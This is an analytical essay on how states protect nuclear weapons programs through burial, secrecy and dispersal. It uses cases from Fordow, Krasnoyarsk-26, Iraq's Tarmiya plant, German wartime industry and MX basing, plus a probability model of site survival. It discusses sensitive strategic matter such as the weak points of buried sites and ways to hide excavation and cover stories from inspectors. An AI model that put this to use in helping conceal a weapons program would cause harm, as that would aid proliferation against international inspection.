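The damage from a power cut depends on what the site does. A store of enriched uranium needs hardly any electricity. A centrifuge plant needs a steady supply, and a sudden cut can destroy machines spinning at full speed, as happened after the 2021 explosion at Natanz. A small centrifuge plant could run on a generator inside the mountain for as long as it had fuel and air. Gaseous diffusion plants and underground data centers use so much electricity that they would find it much harder to generate their own.

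A reactor's most serious weakness is cooling, because the reactor keeps giving off heat after it shuts down. Even deep in rock, it has to draw in water and return it warmer, usually through pipes and pumps near a river or lake, where the rock does not protect them.

The National Academies chapter reports that the harder sites typically have duplicate ventilation, power and communications. Duplicates mean an attacker must find and hit more points at about the same time, but each extra shaft or cable also adds an opening in the rock or a line on a satellite image.

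Functional defeat also leaves the attacker unsure of the result. From above, a tunnel complex with blocked entrances looks much the same whether the equipment inside is wrecked or intact. After the raid on Fordow, defense officials said a conclusive damage assessment would take "quite some time", according to The War Zone's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator's Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future*.

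### What has to come out of the mountain

Digging produces spoil, the broken rock that comes out of a tunnel. Suppose a state hollows out 100,000 cubic meters, the volume of a tunnel 10 meters wide, 10 meters high and a kilometer long. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock because of the gaps between the pieces, so the spoil comes to about 150,000 cubic meters. Trucks that carry 15 cubic meters each would need 10,000 loads to remove it, or about 14 a day for two years. Piled five meters high, the spoil would cover three hectares, roughly four soccer fields.

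Spreading the same job over ten years reduces the traffic to fewer than three loads a day. But the heap ends up the same size, much as slower work leaves the risk of a leak unchanged in Grimes's model. Carrying the rock to a distant dump would shrink the heap near the tunnel but put more trucks on the roads.

The size of the plant matters more than the pace of digging. Habib's plant for one bomb's worth of uranium a year needs 500 square meters of floor. Digging a hall of that area, six meters high, would produce only about 300 truckloads of rock, plus whatever came out of the access tunnels. An ordinary quarry or road project could explain that much rock. Small centrifuge plants are therefore easier to bury without detection, as well as to hide on the surface, while digging space for a reactor or a large enrichment plant leaves a heap that is hard to explain.

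### What analysts can read from above

Analysts compare images taken months or years apart, since change often tells them more than any single picture.

| Visible feature | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil heap | Rough volume dug out, pace of work, whether digging has stopped | How the space divides into halls and tunnels |
| Portals | Number of ways in, largest vehicle that fits, most rock there could be overhead | Where the tunnels lead |
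| Roads | Weight of traffic, links to other sites | What the trucks carry |
| Power lines | How much electricity the site can draw from the grid | What uses it, and whether there are generators inside |
| Air shafts | Where the site may be vulnerable | Which halls they serve |
| Fences and air defenses | How much the owner values the site | Why |

Images from the construction period are especially useful because they show things the owner later covers up. In his briefing, Caine showed the shafts at Fordow as they looked in June 2008, seventeen years before American bombs went down them. He said an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that specializes in buried targets, began studying the site in 2009 and examined the geology, discarded rock, building materials and equipment going in and out. Few sites get that much attention, and the officer also saw highly classified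 intelligence that ordinary satellite images would not provide.

Analysts have much more trouble determining the layout, equipment and purpose. The National Research Council notes that the best way to attack a bunker depends on its depth, size, hardness and arrangement of chambers, and that uncertainty about these makes it harder to predict how much an attack would destroy. A heap of 150,000 cubic meters of excavated material could have come from one large hall or from a kilometer of narrow galleries, which would require different aiming points.

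Outsiders can watch a site being built without learning what it is for. Cook describes checkpoints and what appears to be an explosives store at the Behjatabad site, but these would suit a missile base as well as a nuclear plant. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building work at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in 2026 than at any earlier point in the site's history. Iran says no nuclear activity is taking place there, but outsiders cannot check this because Iran has kept international inspectors out.

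### Two plants built inside mountains

The largest documented attempts to put plutonium production underground were in the Soviet Union and China. In 1950 Stalin approved a plutonium complex inside a granite mountain on the Yenisei River in Siberia, where American bombers could not easily destroy it. The closed town beside it was code-named Krasnoyarsk-26. Tens of thousands of prisoners and soldiers worked on the complex, which is roughly 200 meters or more below the surface. The first reactor started in 1958, eight years after the decision, while the first Soviet production reactor, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, had taken about two years to build. This comparison exaggerates the delay from burial because the Siberian project was much larger, but hollowing out the mountain was still a huge task.

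Krasnoyarsk-26 worked as an underground plant. Two more reactors followed in 1961 and 1964, along with an underground reprocessing plant, and the last reactor ran until 2010. Nobody attacked the complex, so the protection its rock offered was never tested. The reactors also show that a buried plant still depends on the surface. They took their cooling water from the Yenisei, and the first two returned it directly to the river, which carried radioactive contamination downstream.

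China's 816 plant was less successful. In 1966, fearing war with both the United States and the Soviet Union, China decided to build a plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant inside a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing. Work began in 1967. According to Chinese accounts published since the government declassified the site in 2002, some 60,000 people worked on the project, which removed about 1.5 million cubic meters of rock and cost 740 million yuan, or roughly $320 million at the 1984 exchange rate. By the arithmetic above, that much rock would fill about 150,000 trucks, or 24 a day for seventeen years.

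The government stopped work in 1984, with construction about 85 percent complete, because the threat of war had receded and it had other uses for the money. The plant never produced any plutonium, and tourists now visit the caverns.

Both projects had resources that few threatened states could match, and neither was China's or the Soviet Union's only source of plutonium. A state that puts its first plant in a mountain has to wait longer for it, so burial can prolong the program's vulnerability before ending it. The rival can see new roads and excavated rock within months, but the mountain protects nothing until the equipment is inside. If the rival concludes from the digging that the site will soon be out of reach, it has a reason to attack early.

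### Can a buried site stay secret?

A state can bury a plant and still keep some facts about it secret. Secrecy can cover a site's existence, its location or its purpose, and digging does not reveal all three equally.

A state can also use an existing hole. After British bombers hit its rocket center at Peenemünde in August 1943, Germany moved production of the V-2 missile into tunnels near Nordhausen that it had been digging since the 1930s to store fuel. The first missiles were finished around the end of that year. Concentration camp prisoners enlarged the tunnels and built the missiles, and thousands of them died. Digging a new complex of that size would have taken years. Old mines can save time too, and they have roads, power and heaps of waste rock that nobody would find suspicious. But maps and former miners can reveal their layout, some are flooded, and few have chambers of the right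 shape.

Cover stories rely on the same ambiguity, and they work best before a rival has reason to doubt them. The official name of the plant at Krasnoyarsk-26, the Mining and Chemical Combine, would have suited an ordinary mine. The Soviet Union also left the town off its maps, which hid it from Soviet citizens better than from foreign satellites.

In countries that already tunnel a great deal, for subways, dams, highways or missile bases, a new tunnel entrance attracts less notice. According to the National Academies chapter, over half of the strategic sites among the 10,000 were in or near cities. The chapter also describes a two-level command bunker under a six-story army headquarters. The earth dug out for such a bunker could pass for earth from an ordinary foundation.

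The same chapter offers some evidence of how often buried sites escape notice. In 2005 the number of known strategic sites was growing by about 10 percent a year, and the chapter attributes most of that growth to discovery rather than new construction. The list had about 2,000 strategic sites, so American intelligence was finding at least a hundred buried sites a year that it had previously missed, some perhaps for decades.

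That estimate is more than twenty years old, and commercial satellites now photograph most of the world far more often. A large new excavation is therefore less likely to go unnoticed than it was in 2005, but putting an old tunnel to a new use may involve no digging for a satellite to photograph. Fordow falls between these two cases. According to Scientific American, intelligence reports suggest that Iran began building it in 2002, while Iran says it began in 2007. Iran acknowledged the site only in September 2009, and by then the Pentagon had years of images of the digging to study.

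## What extra sites buy and what they expose

A plant inside a mountain concentrates a program in one place, so the state may lose all of it if the protection fails. Dispersal avoids this concentration, but how much it helps depends on whether the extra sites duplicate one another or each carry out one stage of the work.

Duplicate sites let a program survive losses. If an attacker destroys one of four identical workshops, the other three can still make three-quarters of the output. Putting each stage of a process at a different site makes the program more fragile unless each stage has a spare site, because losing one site stops every later stage once stocks run out. It also adds shipments, which an attacker can watch or interrupt. Three stages at three sites need two transport routes. If a government doubles every site, the program can survive the loss of any one of them, but the government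 must then protect six sites and as many as eight routes.

Wartime Germany had both sites that could replace one another and sites that depended on one another. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), bombers in May 1944 knocked out the only workshop that made tail assemblies for the Focke-Wulf company's fighters. Two other firms built the same aircraft under license, so officials supplied Focke-Wulf from those firms' reserves. Germany's largest synthetic rubber plant, at Schkopau, had no substitute for the hydrogen it got from Leuna, an oil plant that the Allies attacked 22 times. The survey's summary volume, *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1945), reports that Schkopau lost its production because of this dependence.

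A nuclear program needs different plants to process uranium ore, enrich the uranium and make a bomb, so it is divided into stages whether or not its government wants to disperse it. But the government can choose which stages to duplicate. The fissile material plant is the most important one to copy, and usually the most expensive.

### Germany's aircraft industry under attack

German aircraft production was fairly spread out before the war. Several factories built each main model, and most of them worked a single shift, so the industry had about twice the capacity it was using. The Air Ministry finished a plan for much wider dispersal in 1942, but the High Command disliked how defensive it was and manufacturers thought it wasteful. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, when American bombers with fighter escorts were already reaching targets deep inside Germany. Officials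 planned to break up 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and had moved production into about 300 by the end of the war.

The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942, despite Allied bombing. Dispersal was only part of the reason, because much of the increase came from spare capacity and from an expansion that Germany had planned before the heaviest raids. The increase was also smaller by weight than by number. But the Allies could no longer cripple the industry by bombing factories, and they lost track of where many of them were. Their official estimate for 1944 was 22,440 aircraft, little more than half the true figure.

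The small plants that Messerschmitt hid in forests were the hardest to find. The company built more than a dozen groups of wooden buildings under the trees, and the Allies never found the exact location of any. But they spotted finished jets beside the highway that served as a runway, and destroyed many of them. Messerschmitt built its forest factory at Gauting in two months for 700,000 marks. An underground plant at Kematen had cost 4.1 million marks after ten months and was still unfinished, with less than half as much production space. The forest factory lost about 50 working hours a month to air raids, while the underground plant lost none.

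Dispersal as a whole caused large production losses. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that Germany lost the production of 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when it reported building 53,000. About half of the loss came from damage to factories, and half from moving and from working inefficiently at scattered sites. The investigators also judged that Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had not dispersed the industry, so dispersal probably caused no net loss of production.

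One German industry leader estimated that scattered production needed 20 percent more workers, including people to move, inspect and keep track of parts. The industry had too few experienced managers to run all the new plants. Every branch also needed its own jigs, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly, and toolmakers could not keep up. Workers had to check these jigs against a master set so that wings from one town would fit fuselages from another, and the master set became harder to circulate as transport got worse.

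Transport was the weakness Germany could not fix. After dispersal, parts that had once crossed a factory yard traveled by rail, sometimes for hundreds of miles. From September 1944 the Allies bombed German railways and canals far more heavily, and weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 cars in August to 214,000 in early March 1945. Assembly plants that bombers had never found ran short of engines and other parts. The railway attacks and the loss of fuel hurt all of German industry, so concentrated factories would have suffered too, but dispersed ones needed more deliveries for every aircraft they finished.

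By then Germany was trying to concentrate production again. When the war ended, it had two half-finished concrete bunker factories of about a million square feet each, with roofs 20 to 30 feet thick.

### Iraq's program after the raid on Osiraq

Unlike Germany, which dispersed an existing industry, Iraq built a dispersed nuclear program after losing its most important site. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the French-supplied Osiraq reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating.

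Three months later Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him the goal was now to build a nuclear weapon in secret. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, gives a similar number of scientists, counts another 20,000 workers, and puts the program's total value at $5 billion to $10 billion. Both men had served on the international inspection teams in Iraq after the 1991 war. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because Jafar argued that its enemies would treat withdrawal as proof of its intentions.

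Iraq spread its effort over methods as well as places. It looked into five ways of enriching uranium, and dropped gaseous diffusion partly because it expected the necessary purchases to attract attention. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which uses a magnetic field to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply, so it lands in a different place from the heavier uranium-238. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* explains that neither Washington nor Moscow expected anyone to revive it. Intelligence agencies also assumed they would detect such a project early because it would be large and use a lot of electricity.

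Iraq built its main separation plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. At full capacity the plant would have held 70 large separators and made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings, and Iraq then used the same plans for a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat, far enough north that one raid could not destroy both.

The second plant gave Iraq little protection. During the Gulf War, American planners thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. The coalition saw how much Iraq valued the site and destroyed it in heavy raids, along with Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings. At the time of the bombing, Tarmiya had eight separators running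 and seventeen in assembly. A copy helps if the attacker knows about only one site, but an exact copy is easy to recognize once the attacker understands the original.

The coalition had started the war knowing very little about the program. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites on January 16, 1991, just before the bombing began. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty and described sixteen of them as main facilities.

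Those figures exaggerate how much escaped attack, because the coalition added targets during the war. Besides Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, it bombed Al Atheer, the center for bomb design. Davis and Kay found that the coalition had also hit most of the plants that processed uranium or made parts for the separators. But it never attacked Al Furat, a site for the centrifuge program. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991), a Pentagon spokesman said planners had taken it for an ordinary industrial plant.

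Inspectors also could not find some of the equipment they believed Iraq had. In September 1991, seven months after the fighting stopped, the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* listed missing items. They included machine tools for making centrifuges, which Iraq had removed from buildings before inspectors arrived.

### Did the 1981 raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

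Like Eisenstadt, Jeremy Tamsett thinks the raid gained valuable time, and Reiter considers Tamsett's version of this case the best argued. Tamsett holds that losing the reactor forced Iraq to give up on plutonium and try to enrich uranium, which led to shortages and engineering problems that it could not overcome. Iraq therefore had no bomb when it went to war in 1991, and inspectors then took the program apart.

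Reiter disagrees, mainly because he thinks the reactor would have been a poor source of plutonium. Estimates of what it could have produced vary widely. The last column below shows how long the reactor would take at each rate to produce 5 kilograms, the amount Reiter says the most sophisticated kind of bomb requires. Iraq might have needed more.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
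|---|---|---|
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Even the slower rates assume that Iraq could have avoided detection, which Reiter doubts. French technicians worked at the reactor, and Iraq had agreed to let them inspect the site until 1989. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up extra fuel, and France could have refused to supply more. Reiter concludes that the raid did not delay Iraq much and may have hastened its work by making Saddam more determined. Iraqi scientists had not finished designing a bomb by 1991, so he thinks Iraq would probably not have had a weapon by then even without the raid.

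Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on several new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, she argues that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is not worthwhile, while one that can already make fissile material may speed up. She also warns that a successful raid can give outsiders a false sense of security.

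The sources disagree about whether Iraq was already trying to build a bomb in 1981. Saddam publicly called the purchase of the reactor in 1975 a first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. But Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel called Hamza a "professional liar", and a former inspector who had co-written an article with Hamza came to think he exaggerated. Iraqi officials who blamed the program on Israel had an obvious motive to do so. Davis and Kay, who spoke with the program's leaders, wrote that Iraq's real intentions for the reactor remained unknown.

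The dispute is about what Iraq would have done if the reactor had survived, which no document can settle. Iraq's new methods had clearly produced little by 1991. Tarmiya had made about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, and Iraq had one working centrifuge in August 1990. Reiter cites an estimate by David Albright, a former inspector, that Iraq could have had enough material for two bombs by 1995.

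Dispersal may have slowed Iraq's program, which paid for several enrichment methods and two copies of its largest plant before any of them worked. A program that puts the same people and money into one method may finish sooner, but a single strike could then set it back by years.

### Moving 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

A government can leave some duplicate sites empty and still get some of their benefit, if the attacker cannot tell which ones are empty. The United States planned to do this with the MX, a large nuclear missile it developed in the 1970s because it feared that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy missiles in fixed silos.

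*The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (Sevin 2019) describes the MX missile basing plan that President Carter adopted. The Air Force would have moved 200 missiles at random among 4,600 hardened shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. The shelters would have been about a mile apart so that one warhead could not disable two. To be sure of destroying every missile, the Soviet Union would have had to hit all 4,600 shelters, or 23 for each missile, but only 200 if it could find out which were occupied.

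The plan therefore depended on keeping the missiles' locations secret every time they moved. The Air Force intended to use dummy loads so that observers could not tell a real delivery from a fake one. Arms control made this harder, because the Soviet Union needed to confirm that the United States had not filled the empty shelters with extra missiles. Designers added roof ports so that the Soviets could inspect the shelters by satellite, but the ports complicated the structures, raised their cost and may have weakened them.

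President Reagan ordered a review in 1981 and then canceled the plan. Sevin lists doubts that the missiles' locations would stay secret, worries about how the Soviet threat would grow, and environmental objections. The Soviet Union could have answered more shelters with more warheads. The shelter clusters would have covered about 8,000 square miles, of which the government would have fenced off only 25 to 33. Many people in Nevada and Utah opposed the plan. The Air Force eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos.

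Missiles can be hidden by moving them among many sites because they remain useful while idle. A stock of enriched uranium could be moved this way too, but a working factory cannot. Even moving production equipment is difficult, as Iraq found in 1991 when it tried to keep its separators from inspectors. A single separator magnet was about 5.5 meters across and weighed more than 50 tons. Observers saw large round objects that crews repeatedly buried, dug up and moved. On June 28 inspectors at a military compound climbed a water tower and watched about 100 trucks leave by the back. They drove around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraq admitted to its enrichment programs soon afterwards.

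### The price of China's Third Front

China's Third Front dispersed industry on a national scale. In 1964 Mao Zedong began building a second industrial base in the mountains of the interior to keep the country supplied if an enemy destroyed or occupied the factories near the coast and in the northeast. The 816 plutonium plant at Fuling was one of the Third Front's projects. Planners told builders to put factories near mountains, scatter them and hide them.

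According to Chinese government figures, the Third Front took nearly 40 percent of the country's spending on new plants and infrastructure between 1964 and 1980. Much of that spending was due to the locations. The railway from Chengdu to Kunming needed more than 400 tunnels, and builders spread the workshops of a single truck factory at Shiyan over about 30 kilometers of mountain valleys. Parts and workers had to travel between buildings that would have been side by side in an ordinary factory.

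The economist Barry Naughton, in *The Third Front* (1988), estimated that the campaign had left China's industrial output 10 to 15 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The estimate is rough because it depends on how well China would have spent the money elsewhere. Some inland regions also gained railways and industry that they still use. In the 1980s the government closed or merged some of the worst-located factories and moved others to cities.

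No one attacked China, so the Third Front was never tested in war. It may have helped deter an attack, but so did China's large army and, from 1964, its nuclear weapons. Few states could afford to divert so much investment for so long. Building slowly in remote places would also leave a smaller country vulnerable for longer, as building underground does.

### How one source can expose several sites

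Every new site needs its own staff, guards, suppliers and deliveries. The German official estimated a 20 percent increase in workers. If the number of people who know a secret grew by that much, the risk of a leak would rise by about a fifth in Grimes's model, as long as the risk is low. Guards and fences can also draw attention. Iraq left Tarmiya without air defenses or rows of fences and instead put a military exclusion zone around the whole area.

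Each small site can still be hard to find. After the German aircraft industry dispersed, Allied intelligence on it got worse, partly because many of the new plants were in ordinary buildings such as textile mills. Iraq also divided its projects into compartments, as Groves had done in the Manhattan Project, and used several names for the same place, which still complicates attempts to list its facilities.

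Some people have to know how a program's sites fit together. Managers decide what each plant makes, and clerks keep records of purchases, staff and shipments. A rival that recruits one of these people or obtains the records can learn about many sites at once. Duplicate sites share designs and often suppliers, and sites that handle different stages of one process have to exchange materials, so a rival can also use these links to trace one site from another.

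Iraq lost much of its secrecy through a defector and seized records. While the first inspection team was in the country in May 1991, an electrical engineer defected and described a huge electromagnetic separation project. His account made it much easier for inspectors to work out what Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were for. That September, inspectors found the weapons program's purchasing and staff records in central Baghdad, across the street from hotels where inspection teams had stayed for months. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days, but about 70,000 pages reached Vienna. The papers seized that month linked Al Atheer to the bomb project.

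Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons industries. When he defected in 1995, Iraq handed over hidden material before it knew what he would reveal. According to exportcontrols.info, this included more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fiber for more than 1,000 centrifuges.

This information came too late to guide the 1991 bombing. If the engineer had defected a year earlier, the coalition could have put both separation plants on its target list before the war began.

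## How the three methods combine, with a worked comparison

Secrecy, hardening and dispersal each change a different number in the attacker's odds, so simple arithmetic can compare them. Suppose an attacker finds a site with probability q and, having found it, destroys it with probability k. The program loses the site only if both things happen, so:

chance of survival = 1 − qk

Secrecy lowers q, hardening lowers k, and dispersal adds sites. The table compares three ways of protecting a program. A "soft" site has no hardening. The values of q and k are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real program.

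| Posture | q | k | Chance that each site survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden soft site | 0.4 | 0.95 | 62% |
| One known hardened site | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Eight soft sites | 0.6 | 0.9 | 46% |

Each of the eight sites is easier to find than the single hidden one, because deliveries and shared staff link it to the others, but slightly harder to destroy, because the attacker has to divide its forces.

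A state can also bury a site it is trying to hide, but digging makes the site easier to find. If burial cuts k from 0.95 to 0.4, the site is safer as long as the chance of discovery stays below 95 percent. If a shallow bunker cuts k only to 0.7, the chance of discovery must stay below about 54 percent, and above that the site is less safe than if it had not been buried.

### How much has to survive

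On average, 46 percent of the eight-site program survives, which is less than with either single site. But if the attacker finds and destroys each site independently of the others, the chance of losing all eight is 0.54 to the eighth power, or 0.7 percent.

The result is very different if the program needs most of its sites, or if one leak can expose them all. In the last column below, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of finding all eight sites and a 40 percent chance of finding none.

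| Sites that must survive | Independent discoveries | One leak reveals all or none |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99% | 74% |
| At least 2 | 94% | 51% |
| At least 4 | 55% | 40% |
| At least 6 | 10% | 40% |
| All 8 | 0.2% | 40% |

Linked discoveries hurt a program that needs only one surviving site, because a single leak can lead to the loss of every site, but they help a program that needs six, because 40 percent of the time the attacker finds nothing and every site survives. When discoveries are independent, the attacker nearly always finds some sites.

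A state with eight separate sites may need only one to survive if they hold copies of its records or stocks of fissile material, but it needs all eight if each houses a different stage of one process and there are no spares.

Engineers who study attacks on infrastructure have modeled the same problem. *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender that divides a budget between building extra units and protecting each one, and measures damage by unmet demand. *Meeting a demand vs. enhancing protections in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) distinguishes losses caused by an attack from those a defender accepts in advance by building too few units to meet demand. A program that spends too much on protection to produce what it needs has the second kind of loss even if nobody attacks.

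### What nuclear arsenals show about the three methods

The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of Lieber and Press's work on nuclear arsenals, shows how far accurate weapons have undermined hardening. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo at a known location. By 2017 the chance was about 90 percent.

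Attackers can also aim more warheads at each silo. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, explains that planners used to assign at most two, because one explosion could destroy or deflect the next warhead to arrive. Better accuracy has greatly reduced that problem. If each warhead has an independent 90 percent chance of success, an attack on 200 silos would leave about 20 intact with one warhead per silo, about two with two per silo, and probably none with three.

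These figures are for nuclear warheads against silos near the surface, so they are of little use for assessing a hall under 80 meters of rock. Greater accuracy helps an attacker hit a ventilation shaft or tunnel entrance but does not make a conventional bomb go deeper, so it matters more for functional defeat than for destroying the hall.

Sensors have improved too. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares two generations of commercial satellites. A pair of French SPOT satellites, a type first launched in 1986, could photograph a given place once a day and show details about 10 meters across. The 21 SkySat satellites of the American company Planet can photograph a place six times a day on average and show details half a meter across. More than 150 smaller Planet satellites photograph the whole Earth every day at 4-meter resolution.

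Frequent images matter most for things that move, such as missile launchers or a convoy carrying equipment away from inspectors. For a hidden factory, daily coverage of the whole Earth is probably the more important change, because the archive then includes places that nobody had thought to watch.

Some scholars dispute that arsenals have become so vulnerable. Fetter and Sankaran point out that the same technologies may give states new ways to deceive an attacker. Ludvik notes that Lieber and Press based their analysis of mobile missiles on North Korea's road network and concede that the results do not apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China. In *The end of MAD*, which introduces a set of studies of the new technologies, Glaser (2025) concludes that American prospects of destroying enough of a major rival's arsenal to limit the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining".

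Even a small chance of retaliation may deter an attack. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modeled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases China's ability to retaliate was far from assured, and Wu infers that China has set a very low standard for effective deterrence. A factory that needs six of its eight sites, by contrast, stops working if it loses three.

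For arsenals, Press recommends combining hardened weapons with mobile ones, so that an attacker has to solve several different problems. The same reasoning applies to factories. Given the chances in the first table, a pair with one hidden soft site and one known hardened site has an 85 percent chance that at least one survives. That chance is only 64 percent for two hidden soft sites that the same leak would expose. For two hardened sites, it is 84 percent if their fates are independent, but only 60 percent if a weapon that can destroy one can also destroy the other. The mixed pair avoids both kinds of shared failure, although both of its sites survive only 37 percent of the time.

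### Adding time and the cost of more sites

The longer a site has to stay hidden, the more likely it is to be discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent a year, the cumulative chance reaches 40 percent after ten years, which is the value of q in the first table. The site's chance of survival is then 79 percent over five years, 62 percent over ten and 49 percent over fifteen. From the eleventh year, the hidden site is less likely to survive than the known hardened site, which has a 60 percent chance.

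More sites mean more chances of a leak. Suppose that each site adds its own 5 percent a year, that any leak exposes the whole network, and that the attacker destroys 90 percent of the sites it finds. This is the chance that at least one site survives for ten years:

| Number of sites | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 8 | 58% |
| 10 | 65% |

A second site makes the program less safe, because it greatly raises the risk of exposure and is unlikely to survive once found. The state needs ten sites to do slightly better than with one. Building two or three unhardened copies is therefore a poor choice if they share suppliers, records or managers.

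In the table, every site is a full duplicate with its own staff. If eight sites instead split the work of one equally, and dispersal raises the total risk of a leak by only a fifth, the chance that at least one site survives is about 80 percent, but each site does only an eighth of the work.

Protection also reduces output and slows building. The next comparison adds a fourth posture, an open program that builds one soft site as fast as it can. The rival knows about this site from the start, and each year there is a 30 percent chance that it decides to attack. The output figures show what each program could produce if nobody attacked it. The delay charge takes 10 percent off the value of the finished program for each year of building.

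| Posture | Years to finish | Output if intact | Average share surviving | After charging for output | After charging for output and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden soft site | 10 | 50% | 62% | 31% | 11% |
| One known hardened site | 8 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 26% |
| Eight soft sites | 6 | 80% | 46% | 37% | 20% |
| One open soft site, built fast | 3 | 100% | 38% | 38% | 27% |

The hidden site has the best chance of surviving, but it ranks last once its small output and late completion are counted. The open program moves from last to first. Its lead over the hardened site is too small to mean much, and the hardened site ranks first if delay reduces a program's value by less than about 9 percent a year.

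These averages are appropriate for a factory whose partial output is useful. If one surviving site were enough, the eight sites would start with a 99 percent chance that at least one survives, or 74 percent if discoveries were linked.

### When a fast open program beats a slow hidden one

When the yearly risk is small, the total risk is roughly the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years, as in Grimes's formula for leaks. An open program is therefore safer than a hidden one if working openly shortens the job by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. Finishing in three years instead of ten offsets roughly a threefold increase in yearly risk.

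If survival is all that matters, the three-year open program does better than the ten-year hidden one as long as the rival's chance of attacking stays below about 16 percent a year. Discounting the value of each program by 10 percent for each year of delay raises that limit to about 36 percent. Counting the hidden program's lower output as well raises it to about 53 percent. If the rival is almost certain to attack in the first year, the open program has about a 5 percent chance of surviving, and hiding is better even after accounting for delay and lower output.

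How much a delay matters depends on why the state wants the weapon. A government that expects an invasion within five years gains little from a bomb that will be ready in ten, but one that wants protection against a distant threat can wait.

This fits Narang's observation that major powers sprint openly, since their yearly risk of attack is low even when everyone knows about the program. States that hide their programs usually expect an attack soon after discovery, so they accept slow progress that would make little sense for a major power.

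### What the model leaves out

The model treats each site as either intact or destroyed. Real attacks often cause partial damage, which the owner repairs unless the attacker strikes again. A single probability of destruction therefore overstates the risk to a program that can rebuild quickly and understates it for one whose rival is willing to bomb it every year.

In the model, the hardened site also has its low k from the start, although rock offers no protection until the work is finished. The comparison therefore overstates the benefit of hardening when a rival is ready to act early.

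The calculations also leave out the number of weapons the attacker has. Eight sites are much safer against a rival that can bomb three of them in a night than against one that can bomb twenty. The model omits decoys and transport between sites as well. Levitin and Hausken's *False targets vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (2009) treats decoys as another use of the same budget, since money spent on a fake site can't be spent on a real one.

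Attackers do not know q either. One that has found a single plant cannot be sure there isn't a second. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) describes China's nuclear deterrent as relying on this kind of doubt, which it calls "first strike uncertainty". A rival that has found everything may still hold back because it fears it has missed something. But an attacker that would be content with a few years' delay can tolerate more doubt than one trying to disarm a nuclear power.

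### When defenses give information away

The model also treats q and k as separate, although an attacker can learn from how a state protects its sites. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem mostly for governments defending against terrorists, so their results apply to weapons programs only by analogy.

*Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell 2007) models a defender that knows which of its sites are weak and an attacker that does not. Extra protection for a weak site reduces the expected loss from an attack there, but it may also reveal the weakness and so invite the attack. Powell finds that the danger of revealing the weakness generally outweighs the benefit of protection when weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, so the defender does best to spread its resources the same way whether or not a site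 is weak. If weak sites are easier to improve, protecting them may be worth the risk. Syria and Iraq faced a similar tradeoff when they left important sites without visible air defenses.

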